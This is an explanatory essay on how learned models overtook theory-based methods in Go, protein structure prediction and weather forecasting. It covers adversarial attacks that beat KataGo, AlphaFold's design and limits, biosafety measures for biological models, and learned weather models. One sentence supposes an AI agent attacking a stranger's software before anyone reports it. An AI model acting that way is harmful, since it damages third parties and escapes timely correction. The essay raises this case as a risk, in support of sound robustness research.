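In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did, but its developer, David Wu, added several improvements. One is a hand-made input that marks stones the opponent can capture in a ladder, a zigzag chase that beginners learn early. These additions, along with changes to the network and training, made KataGo several orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier programs such as ELF OpenGo. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo after the equivalent of 513 days of training on one Nvidia V100 chip. ELF OpenGo was itself superhuman, having won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

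For KataGo, know-how and a little knowledge of Go therefore replaced a great deal of compute. Outsiders can also contribute computing power to its public training run, and by 2022 KataGo's training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 V100 GPU-days.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of it. The program's search predicted KataGo's replies using the outputs of KataGo's own network, but the researchers didn't use the network's weights directly. Their first attack exploited the way games end by getting KataGo to pass while it was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search, and the researchers blocked it with a simple rule before running the training again.

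The second attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, using less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it can't save the ring. Searching further ahead helped only a little. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of games.

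The attacking program otherwise plays Go badly. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, which ratings can't represent. The same attack worked on several other strong programs. *Human games*, a page of the project's website, describes how one of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and then used the same attack to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

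KataGo apparently missed this weakness in training because neither side tried the strategy often enough. The training should have been an excellent way to find weaknesses, since it involved millions of games, each with a clear result and an opponent exactly as strong as KataGo itself. Self-play made the programs far stronger, but it did not protect them from an opponent who looked for their particular mistakes. Levy had exploited Cray Blitz in the same general way in 1984, and Kasparov had exploited Deep Blue in 1996.

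### Three failed defences

Wu responded quickly by adding hand-made positions containing such rings to KataGo's training. From December 2022, a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, started from these positions. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two new ones by training new attackers against each.

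For their first defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which is good at detecting local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. Wu had suggested that the focus on local patterns might be the problem, because a method that correctly judges small groups could fail on a large ring.

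| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Hand-made positions | Exploiting a ban on repeated positions | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
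| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

Attacks beat all of the defences, even though KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move. The two attacks on the nine-round defence took 26% and less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender. The defences still made attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the defender searched 4,096.

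Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A person who understands the original trick can deal with all of them about equally well, and can explain the defence to a novice. KataGo learned to counter particular versions without learning the general idea. Changing the network didn't solve the problem, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program faces only an opponent that plays the way it does. They suggest training against more varied opponents. In their nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them, so cheaper compute could help.

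In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin began the deciding game with a two-stone advantage, which gave him a 99% chance of winning by KataGo's estimate. He had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. 천 (2026), in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*, reports that Shin had lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move. The last game was mostly a contest over territory, with no major fight, so Shin doesn't seem to have used the ring attack. The match shows that a very good player with a head start can beat KataGo, but it is little evidence of whether the old weakness remains.

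### Fixed rules, a clear score and harmless failure

Chess and Go are close to ideal for replacing theory with compute. Their rules never change, so a program trained last year faces the same game today. A computer can play a game in seconds, and the result is beyond dispute. Stockfish's developers can therefore measure a 2-point difference in playing strength without understanding what causes it. Developers have no such score for whether a language model gives good medical advice, and the model's users will ask about things that were not in any test.

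Failure in Go is also harmless, because the worst result is a lost game. Wu could publish KataGo, learn about the ring from people who had beaten it, add some training positions and wait for the next attack. That was reasonable, and a developer who doesn't understand its system can do a lot of good by repairing failures as others report them. But it would be a poor way to discover that an AI agent will attack a stranger's software, because the attack may do harm before anyone reports it.

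Tseng and colleagues argue that if developers can't make a program reliable in Go, they will probably find it even harder in less orderly settings. The comparison may not fully apply to language models, because KataGo learned only from its own games, whereas language models begin with text by millions of people, including many descriptions of mistakes and tricks. Their training data may therefore include failures that self-play would never reveal. This advantage may shrink as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model, like KataGo, learns largely from its own attempts.

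## Protein structure: accurate prediction without a theory of folding

Learned models overtook older methods of predicting protein structure without a theory of how proteins fold. They used fairly little compute and relied mostly on data that biologists had already collected. Chess and Go programs can make their own training data by playing more games, but nobody can do this for proteins, because finding the structure of a single one in a laboratory can take months or years.

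A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. They call each link a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. The prediction problem is to work out the positions of the atoms from the letters. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) traces this problem to a 1961 experiment by Christian Anfinsen, which showed that the sequence encodes the shape, with some important exceptions.

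### Physics and the blind contest

In theory, a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy:

predicted shape = the shape that minimises E(shape, sequence)

The physics approach is to write down E and search for its minimum. *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science* describes the usual tool, a force field, which adds up terms for bond lengths and angles, electric charges, the packing of atoms and the surrounding water. A computer then moves the atoms in tiny time steps (molecular dynamics) or tries random changes and mostly keeps those that lower the energy (Monte Carlo sampling).

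Both the formula and the search are difficult, because force fields are approximations and the number of possible shapes is enormous. If each of 100 residues could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Molecular dynamics doesn't have to try them all, but each step covers about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating a protein that folds in a millisecond takes about a trillion steps. The method that uses the most theory therefore also needs the most compute.

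Since 1994 a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has compared methods every two years. The organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. Entrants can't tune their methods to the answers, and independent assessors score the results. A common score, GDT_TS, is the average of four percentages: the residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

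Early methods for predicting protein structure drew on the biophysics of folding, but methods based on known structures soon did better, well before AlphaFold (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022, *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*). According to the review *Protein folding* (2021), three of the most successful later methods relied on recognising patterns rather than on a thermodynamic theory. Even so, progress was slow until deep learning arrived. On proteins with no known relative to copy from, the average score rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 averaged 85.1.

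### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases of protein sequences, the largest of which covers about 2.2 billion, for relatives of the protein. It lines up the related sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). The alignment contains clues about shape, because residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution. For example, if residues 20 and 75 touch and a mutation makes one of them larger, the protein may work only if the other becomes smaller. Where laboratories have solved the structures of close relatives, the network can also use up to four of them as templates.

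The main part of the network, which DeepMind calls the Evoformer, has 48 blocks. They work on two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of residues. Each block updates both tables using attention, in which every entry takes in information from the others according to learned weights. When the network updates residue *i* within a sequence, the weight of residue *j* is proportional to

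exp(match between *i* and *j* + bias from the pair table)

The network computes the match from its current description of the two residues. If the pair table suggests they are close together, the bias can make them exchange more information. The network also updates the pair table from the sequence table in every block, so it can use evidence from evolution to correct its guesses about geometry, and vice versa.

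Distances in real space must satisfy the triangle inequality. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A can be at most 10 from C. The designers didn't force the pair table to obey this rule, but they arranged its updates in triangles, so that the entries for A–B and B–C affect the entry for A–C.

A second part, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a small rigid object with a position and an orientation. All the residues start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them over several rounds. It can break the chain during these rounds, which lets distant parts of the protein improve at the same time. The network then feeds its output back in and runs three more times. Finally, an ordinary force field adjusts the bonds to remove small chemical errors, but this doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

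AlphaFold 2 also estimates how reliable its prediction is for each residue, on a scale from 0 to 100. Jumper and colleagues checked these estimates on 10,795 protein chains that were not in the training data. For whole chains, the best fit was

actual accuracy = 0.997 × predicted accuracy − 1.17

A chain with a predicted score of 90 scores about 89 on average, although individual chains vary (the correlation was 0.76). These predicted scores help identify which structures are likely to be wrong, and the network learned to produce them from examples, like everything else it learned.

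### What it took to build

At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2's typical error along a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

The main training run used 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days. That is at most about 7 × 10²¹ operations at the chips' peak speed, a few per cent of GPT-3's training compute. (The 10²⁰ that Pilz and colleagues give for AlphaFold probably refers to the smaller version from 2018.) The total was higher, because DeepMind first trained another model and used it to predict about 350,000 structures, which made up three quarters of the final model's training examples. It must also have run many experiments whose compute is not counted in the paper. Still, many organisations could have afforded this much compute in 2020.

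AlphaFold 2's developers could not have afforded to produce its training data themselves. Laboratories had already determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins and deposited them in the public Protein Data Bank. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) credits AlphaFold's success partly to these decades of experiments. AlphaZero had learned from self-play, but AlphaFold 2 learned from these structures, which took a great deal of skilled human work to determine. It therefore relied on measurements of folded proteins instead of a theory of folding, and compute made it possible to learn from them.

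AlphaFold 2 also contained expert knowledge. Its designers knew that co-evolving residues tend to touch, that the distances between residues must be possible in three-dimensional space, and that rotating a protein doesn't change its shape. They built this last fact into the structure module through a property called equivariance. But they built in little about folding itself. For example, the network learned to place hydrogen bonds correctly without any formula for scoring them.

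### What AlphaFold 3 dropped

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, drugs and other molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model without much of what was built into its predecessor. It no longer treats residues as rigid objects or describes side chains by their angles. It has no built-in equivariance and no training penalties for impossible chemistry, and it processes the alignment far less. It starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step, a method called diffusion that is also used to generate images.

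Part of the reason was practical, since rules designed for amino acids don't fit arbitrary drug molecules. The team had also found that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module made the system only slightly less accurate. The review *How the technologies behind self-driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL-E2 are changing structural biology* (2024) remarks that AlphaFold 3 abandons nearly everything people had thought made the structure module work.

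This looks like Sutton's bitter lesson, and compute may have helped. AlphaFold 3's training ran through about 38 million examples, compared with about 10 million in the first stage of AlphaFold 2's. But AlphaFold 3 also used more kinds of data and a new method, so nobody can say how much of the lost knowledge the extra compute replaced.

Without that knowledge, the diffusion model tended to predict neat structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. DeepMind corrected this by also training it on predictions from an older AlphaFold model, which shows such parts as long, loose loops. This in effect used the older model's output to restore something the designers had removed.

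### Smaller teams catch up

DeepMind published detailed descriptions of both models, and others soon rebuilt them. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, reproduced AlphaFold 2 along with its training code, which DeepMind had not released. According to *OpenProteinSet*, a related paper on the training data, one version was trained on 44 Nvidia A100 chips. That version scored 73.8 on 90 targets from the next CASP, against 74.6 for AlphaFold 2, a difference well within the margin of error. The team lacked the resources for the whole training procedure, so it used DeepMind's finished model to produce the predicted structures for training, which makes OpenFold partly a distilled model.

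Ahdritz and colleagues, the experts who built it, included systems biologists from Columbia and Harvard, engineers from Nvidia, and scientists from Genentech and several protein-design companies.

Boltz-1 is a better test of whether outsiders can enter the field, because computer scientists led it. It came out in November 2024, about six months after AlphaFold 3. Ouyang's *Democratizing science with Boltz-1* reports that PhD students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it in four months. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues' *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (2024) has 13 authors, compared with 48 for the AlphaFold 3 paper, and reports that training AlphaFold 3 took about four times as much computing time as training Boltz-1. On a test set of 541 recent structures, AlphaFold 3 was slightly more accurate overall, probably because it handled RNA and DNA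 better. For proteins binding to each other or to small molecules, the differences were within the margin of error.

Wohlwend and colleagues attribute some of the saving in compute to their own improvements, such as a better way of choosing which part of a large structure to train on. They tested these only on smaller models, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. They also had DeepMind's published design and about 270,000 predicted structures from the OpenFold project to start from. A team that had to produce all this itself would have needed much more compute and time.

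The students' laboratory had far too few chips, and they got the rest from the US Department of Energy and Genesis Therapeutics, a drug company, so cheap chips were not what let them enter the field. They also needed to know some biology, because much of the work was in making sense of the Protein Data Bank, which is full of inconsistencies. In MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*, Wohlwend calls this domain knowledge that one has to acquire, and adds: "There are no shortcuts." The students were new to building a model on this scale, but they had experience with machine learning and molecules. Corso had previously worked on DiffDock, a model that predicts how drugs attach to proteins.

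Other open models have similar origins. Chai-1 comes from Chai Discovery, a start-up whose founders include Joshua Meier, who had worked on protein language models at Meta. RosettaFold-3 continues the Rosetta project, which has been one of the leading efforts in the field since long before deep learning. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* reports that the model narrows the gap with AlphaFold 3. A large consortium led by Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia built OpenFold3, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium released OpenFold3's training data and described the model as competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most of the molecule types it had tested.

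Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025) report in *Boltz-2* that their second model is slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3 at predicting structures. The gap is clearer for antibodies. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* (2026) cites a benchmark on which AlphaFold 3 got 47.9% of complexes right, well ahead of the other models. But Boltz-2 also predicts how tightly a drug will bind, which AlphaFold 3 doesn't. On some tests these predictions are nearly as accurate as physical simulations, and they take at least 1,000 times less compute to run. To build this feature, the team standardised millions of laboratory measurements with help from the drug company Recursion.

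### Do the models know any physics?

Outeiral and colleagues tested whether seven programs that predict a protein's final structure also predict how it folds. They used 170 proteins for which experiments had shown whether the chain folds in one step or passes through an intermediate shape. They recorded the partly finished structures that each program produced on the way to a prediction, treated each series as a folding path, and counted its steps.

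The best of the seven, RoseTTAFold, classified about 61% of the proteins correctly, while a formula that used only chain length classified 66% correctly. AlphaFold 2 also reached 61%, although the researchers had only one AlphaFold 2 path per protein. The programs did slightly better than chance, so their paths contain some information about folding. But the quality of a program's final structures was only weakly related to how well it predicted the steps.

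Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, came to a more favourable conclusion. They suspected that AlphaFold 2 had learned something like the energy function E, and that it needed the alignment mainly to find the right region to search. To test this, they gave it a sequence and a candidate structure but no related sequences, and scored each candidate as

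score = confidence per residue × confidence in the overall shape × similarity of candidate to output

The score includes the last factor because AlphaFold 2's confidence applies to its own output, which may differ from the candidate. On 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each, the average rank correlation between this score and the candidates' true quality was 0.925, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta's hand-designed energy function and 0.831 for DeepAccNet, the best learned method until then. AlphaFold 2 could therefore identify good structures among the candidates, even though its own predictions were poor when it had neither an alignment nor a candidate.

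Many of the 133 proteins may have been in AlphaFold 2's training data, but the method also beat every entrant in CASP14's contest for judging structures, where the targets were new. Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" to mean a function that is best near the real structure, not a physical quantity measured in joules.

The two results are compatible. AlphaFold 2 seems to have learned to compare final shapes, which can be done without knowing how a protein reaches them. Outeiral and colleagues studied the route by which proteins fold. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 only on final structures, so there is little reason to expect it to predict that route.

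A harder test is to change a protein in a way that should matter according to physics. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) did this with AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics…*. One of the proteins they used was CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They replaced the 11 residues that touch ATP and had each model predict where ATP would go. They also ran physical simulations as a check.

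| Change to the binding site | Chance that ATP stays bound in the simulation | Where the models put ATP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | The correct site |
| Smallest residue (glycine) throughout | 42% | Much the same place, in all four models |
| Bulky residue (phenylalanine) throughout | 0% | In or near the old site, sometimes overlapping the protein's atoms |
| Residues with opposite properties | 0% | Still in the old site |

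The glycine test is weak evidence against the models, since the simulation also left ATP bound much of the time. The other two tests are much stronger evidence. When the researchers repeated the tests with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes, the model kept the same prediction for more than half of the complexes it had originally got right, even after the binding site was gone.

Masters and colleagues suggest that a protein with 11 altered residues still has the same relatives in the databases, so the model receives nearly the same alignment as before and gives nearly the same answer. The test is slightly unfair, because the models learned from molecules that do bind and they have to put ATP somewhere. But drug researchers often need to know whether a molecule binds at all, and a high-confidence prediction that places it in a ruined site would mislead them. Confidence scores didn't solve the problem,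 since between 42% and 52% of complexes scoring above 80 still had the molecule in its old position.

*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026) also finds that accuracy depends strongly on how similar a complex is to the training data. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) examines proteins that change from one fold to another. When researchers retrained AlphaFold 2's network on data that excluded the proteins' alternative shapes, it predicted 57% of the alternatives that kept the same fold but consistently failed on those that switched folds.

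The models do contain some chemistry. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) examined OpenFold, Boltz-1 and ESMFold, which replaces the alignment with a protein language model. They found a direction in each network's activity that separates positively charged residues from negatively charged ones. They then altered the activity along that direction without changing the sequence. Giving two neighbouring strands the same charge pushed them apart by about 10 ångströms in ESMFold, and giving two helices opposite charges drew them together. Random changes of the same size had weaker effects.

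In all three models, the early blocks pass chemical information such as charge into the pair table, and the later blocks turn that table into something like a map of distances. The researchers could change the structure a model predicted by moving part of another model's pair table into its own. This is real knowledge of the models' internals, and it came from a university team working on open weights. It also helps explain Masters and colleagues' results. The networks have learned that opposite charges attract, at least in the settings Lu and colleagues tried, but a strong resemblance to a known protein can outweigh the effect of charge on their predictions.

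Some developers have added physics back to their models. Only 43% of Boltz-1's best predictions passed a set of basic checks, such as whether atoms overlap and whether bonds have realistic lengths, compared with 58% for AlphaFold 3 and 27% for Chai-1. Wohlwend and colleagues then added a penalty for each kind of violation, which steers the atoms as the model places them. This raised the share that passed to 97%, with about the same accuracy. The physics is elementary, but the developers had to know which rules the model was breaking in order to choose the penalties.

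### Safeguards on biological models

Models that help researchers design medicines might also help someone design something harmful. Structure prediction contributes only a small part of that risk, and models that generate new proteins or genomes contribute more. In either case, a design can cause harm only if someone makes it.

The best-known voluntary rules focus on that last step. In March 2024, more than 90 scientists, including the protein designer David Baker, published commitments on developing AI for protein design responsibly. Among other things, they promised to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Like cutting off an AI agent's internet access, screening works even if nobody understands the model involved. But nobody enforces the commitments, and they don't apply to people who didn't sign them.

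Two developers withheld training data as a safeguard. EvolutionaryScale trained the open version of ESM3 without viral sequences or listed toxins. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes ESM3 as covering the sequence, structure and function of proteins. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, its 2025 model of DNA, without data on viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. A developer needs to know biology to decide what to leave out, but doesn't need to know how the model works inside. The protection is limited, because a skilled person could fine-tune the open weights on the missing data.

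Most developers have done less. Epoch AI surveyed roughly 370 biological models and found safeguards of any kind in about 3% of them, though many of the models probably don't need any. In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological tools and put 13 in their highest category of concern, and eight of those 13 were fully open.

DeepMind consulted more than 50 outside experts about the risks and benefits of AlphaFold 3 before releasing it. It also limits who may use the model. Academics and non-profit organisations can run it but can't see the training code (Drug Discovery Online, 2025). Excluding drug companies looks more like a way to protect a business than to prevent misuse, and it was one of the reasons the MIT students built Boltz-1. They released their model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it for any purpose.

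Biologists and experienced modellers built most of these systems, so ignorance of biology is unlikely to explain the missing safeguards. Academic scientists are used to publishing everything, seldom have money for safety testing, and may reasonably think that their own model adds little danger.

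## Weather forecasting: learned models beside physical ones

Meteorologists have for decades based their forecasts on a physical theory of the atmosphere that works, whereas the theory of protein folding had never predicted structures well before learned models overtook it. Learned models now beat the physical forecasts on most standard scores and need a tiny fraction of the compute to run. But the large weather centres still run their physical models every day, partly because most learned models depend on them.

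### Forecasting from equations

Physical forecasting, or numerical weather prediction, divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and gives each one a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. The equations of motion and the laws for heat and moisture determine how fast each value is changing. In the simplest version of the method, a computer applies

next state = current state + rate of change × time step

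over and over until it reaches the end of the forecast. If incoming air is cooling a box by 0.6°C an hour, a ten-minute step lowers its temperature by 0.1°C. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation with one of the world's best physical models, uses boxes roughly 10 kilometres across. Many clouds and gusts are smaller than that, so the modellers add formulas for their average effect. These formulas are the main source of uncertainty in how physical models represent the atmosphere, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026).

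The computer also needs a starting state, but weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure only parts of the atmosphere. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the centre combines their observations with a recent short-range forecast, a process called data assimilation. In outline, it looks for the state with the smallest total of

misfit to the earlier forecast + misfit to the observations

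where more reliable information counts for more. Suppose the earlier forecast for some place is 20°C, a thermometer there reads 22°C, and the forecast's typical error is twice the thermometer's. The weights depend on the square of the typical error, so the thermometer counts four times as much and the best estimate is 21.6°C. ECMWF does this for the whole atmosphere at once. The result, called an analysis, is the starting point for the next forecast.

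A large weather centre repeats all this several times a day on a supercomputer. It also runs the model dozens of times from slightly different starting states to see how uncertain the forecast is. If 10 of the 50 runs in this ensemble show a storm reaching a city, the chance of that happening is about 20%.

### Learning from past weather

A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network:

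state in six hours = network(current state)

The developer trains the network on pairs of past weather states six hours apart, to predict the later state from the earlier one. To forecast further ahead, the model takes each output as its next input, and after 20 steps it has a forecast for five days ahead.

The past states usually come from about 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's hourly record of the global atmosphere. ECMWF produced ERA5 by data assimilation, combining measurements with the version of its physical model that was in service in 2016 (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026, *Farewell to the external AI models*). Over parts of the ocean with few instruments, much of the record comes from applying the model's equations to observations made elsewhere. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns a good deal of atmospheric theory even if its developer knows none, much as AlphaFold relied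 on structures that biologists had worked out. Training on ERA5 is a little like distilling the physical model, except that real measurements have corrected the model's output.

Most learned models also need the physical model for every new forecast, because they start from an analysis, an estimate of the current atmosphere that the physical model helps produce. ECMWF is trying to remove the physical model from both training and forecasting. Its prototype, AI-DOP, learns only from observations and estimates the starting state from the latest 30 hours of observations. In November 2026 ECMWF was running two versions every day, with grid points about 100 and 30 kilometres apart. If this approach becomes as accurate as the others, a developer could do without atmospheric theory even in the training data. The developer would still need satellites, weather stations and people who know how to process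 their measurements.

### Who built the models and what they cost

One person could enter this field for a few hundred dollars. In *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, Keisler (2022) trained a global model in five and a half days on a single Nvidia A100 chip for about $370. Based on the chip's peak speed, training took at most about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 2% of AlphaFold 2's main training run.

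Keisler's model describes the atmosphere with six variables, such as temperature and humidity, at 13 heights above each of 65,160 points. That makes about 5 million numbers, and the model can forecast them five days ahead in 0.8 seconds. On a coarse grid, it was about as accurate as ECMWF's physical model. The comparison slightly favored Keisler's model, because it ignored the finer detail in ECMWF's forecasts and started the learned model from ERA5, which isn't ready in time for a real forecast.

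Keisler didn't build in any physical law, such as conservation of momentum, but needed a lot of engineering know-how. One of the most important choices was to measure each variable's error relative to how much that variable normally changes in three hours. Keisler also trained the network on chains of 4, then 8, then 12 steps, so that it learned to handle errors in its own earlier predictions. Starting on a coarser grid and moving to a finer one also improved the results, "for reasons we do not understand".

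By the end of 2022, models from large technology companies had overtaken Keisler's. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) calls Huawei's Pangu-Weather the first learned model to surpass physical forecasts. Google DeepMind's GraphCast outperformed ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, according to *Decomposing weather forecasting into advection and convection with neural networks* (2024). Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) report that GraphCast predicts hundreds of variables ten days ahead in under a minute. Its grid points are a quarter of a degree apart, compared with one degree in Keisler's model, so it has 16 times as many and takes much more compute to train. Nvidia built FourCastNet and Microsoft Research built Aurora.

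None of these companies was an established weather forecaster. They could have afforded a supercomputer long before, but a competitive physical model takes decades of specialised work, and a learned model let them skip most of it. Weather forecasting is therefore good evidence that newcomers who know less of the theory behind a task can reach the frontier. However, the newcomers that stayed at the frontier had plenty of money and very good machine-learning researchers.

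The early models each gave a single forecast. DeepMind's GenCast produces ensembles using diffusion, the method behind AlphaFold 3. Meteorologists often judge ensembles by the continuous ranked probability score:

score = average distance from members to outcome − ½ × average distance between members

A lower score is better. The second term improves the score of an ensemble that shows uncertainty, but spreading the forecasts more than necessary makes the first term worse. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for temperature near the ground over land throughout 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, GenCast scored 17% better than ECMWF's physical ensemble, and WeatherNext 2, a newer DeepMind model, scored 25% better. But weather services usually correct a physical forecast statistically before they issue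 it. A standard correction improved the score of ECMWF's ensemble by 14%, which left GenCast only slightly ahead.

### Weather services adopt the method

ECMWF's own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), entered daily service on 25 February 2025 (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026, *AIFS Single 1.1.0*). According to ECMWF, it outperformed physical models by up to 20% and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast (Gizmodo, *Europe's New AI Weather Model Is Faster, Smarter, and Free*). In July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble of 51 learned forecasts, and it upgraded both systems in May 2026.

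The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed with its own learned models in December 2025. Its single-forecast model uses up to 99.7% less computing than the physical equivalent, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that forecasts from NOAA's learned ensemble stay useful 18 to 24 hours longer than those from the physical one. In early tests, an ensemble combining learned and physical forecasts did better than either alone, which suggests the two kinds of model make different mistakes.

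NOAA built its ensemble from DeepMind's released GraphCast weights, which it fine-tuned on its own recent analyses. This saved compute and engineering compared with training from scratch. In this case, the organisation adapting the model had far more meteorological expertise than most AI developers.

By May 2026 the German and Canadian weather services were also publishing forecasts from learned models, and ECMWF had stopped running the four models built by Huawei, DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia, which Ben Bouallègue and colleagues describe as increasingly out of date. Technology companies led at first, but public weather services caught up within a few years. ECMWF now runs its physical and learned systems side by side, and in December 2026 it announced experimental learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead (Snell, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*).

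### What the models have learned about the atmosphere

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested whether Pangu-Weather had learned any physics. In four classic experiments, they introduced an artificial disturbance in one region and watched how it developed. Each time, it spread and changed shape much as one would predict from earlier research. They had expected an immediate effect all over the globe, because nothing in the training prevented it. They concluded that the model contains realistic physics, at least for situations like these.

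Learned models do much worse on the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors. In the simplest kind of chaos, errors grow at the same rate whatever their size:

error after *t* days = starting error × e^(λ*t*)

The larger λ is, the faster errors grow. If errors double every two days, cutting the initial error to a tenth keeps a forecast useful for about 6.6 days longer, and cutting it to a thousandth adds about 20 days. At that rate, good enough instruments could extend forecasts without limit.

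The real atmosphere is harder to predict, because small errors grow faster than large ones. An error about one gust spreads quickly to the cloud around it, then more slowly to the whole storm. If halving the starting error adds one day to the forecast, and each further halving adds half as much as the one before, the total gain stays below two days however good the instruments become.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that Selz and Craig found in 2023 that learned models don't reproduce the butterfly effect. When researchers start several physical forecasts with tiny differences, the differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, whereas in learned models they grow slowly and at a rate that doesn't depend on their size. Anyone using such a model to decide whether to buy better satellites would greatly overestimate their benefit. Selz and Craig later found the same fault in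 newer models, including GenCast, Aurora and NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with physical equations.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the previous day's weather from today's. A physical simulation run backwards breaks down almost immediately, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. But their network's predictions remained useful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a similar network that predicts forwards. The dynamics these networks have learned are smoother and more reversible than those of the real atmosphere.

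They trace both oddities to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motion. They tested this on a simple mathematical system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, did not reproduce the butterfly effect. Networks given the full data reproduced something like it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate. A network that doesn't represent the fast motion learns only its average effect on the slow variables, so errors in the fast motion can't spoil the rest of the forecast.

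Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. It has separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With one-hour steps, the growth of small errors was more like that in physical models, but forecasts remained useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Part of that drop may come from errors that build up because the one-hour network has to feed its output back in 24 times as often as the 24-hour network.

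If the explanation is right, learned models forecast well partly because they leave out some of the physics. The explanation may also account for why 40 years of records were enough for these models. Researchers once estimated that forecasting from past weather alone would take 10³⁰ years of records, but they assumed a cruder method, which looks for a past day that closely matches today.

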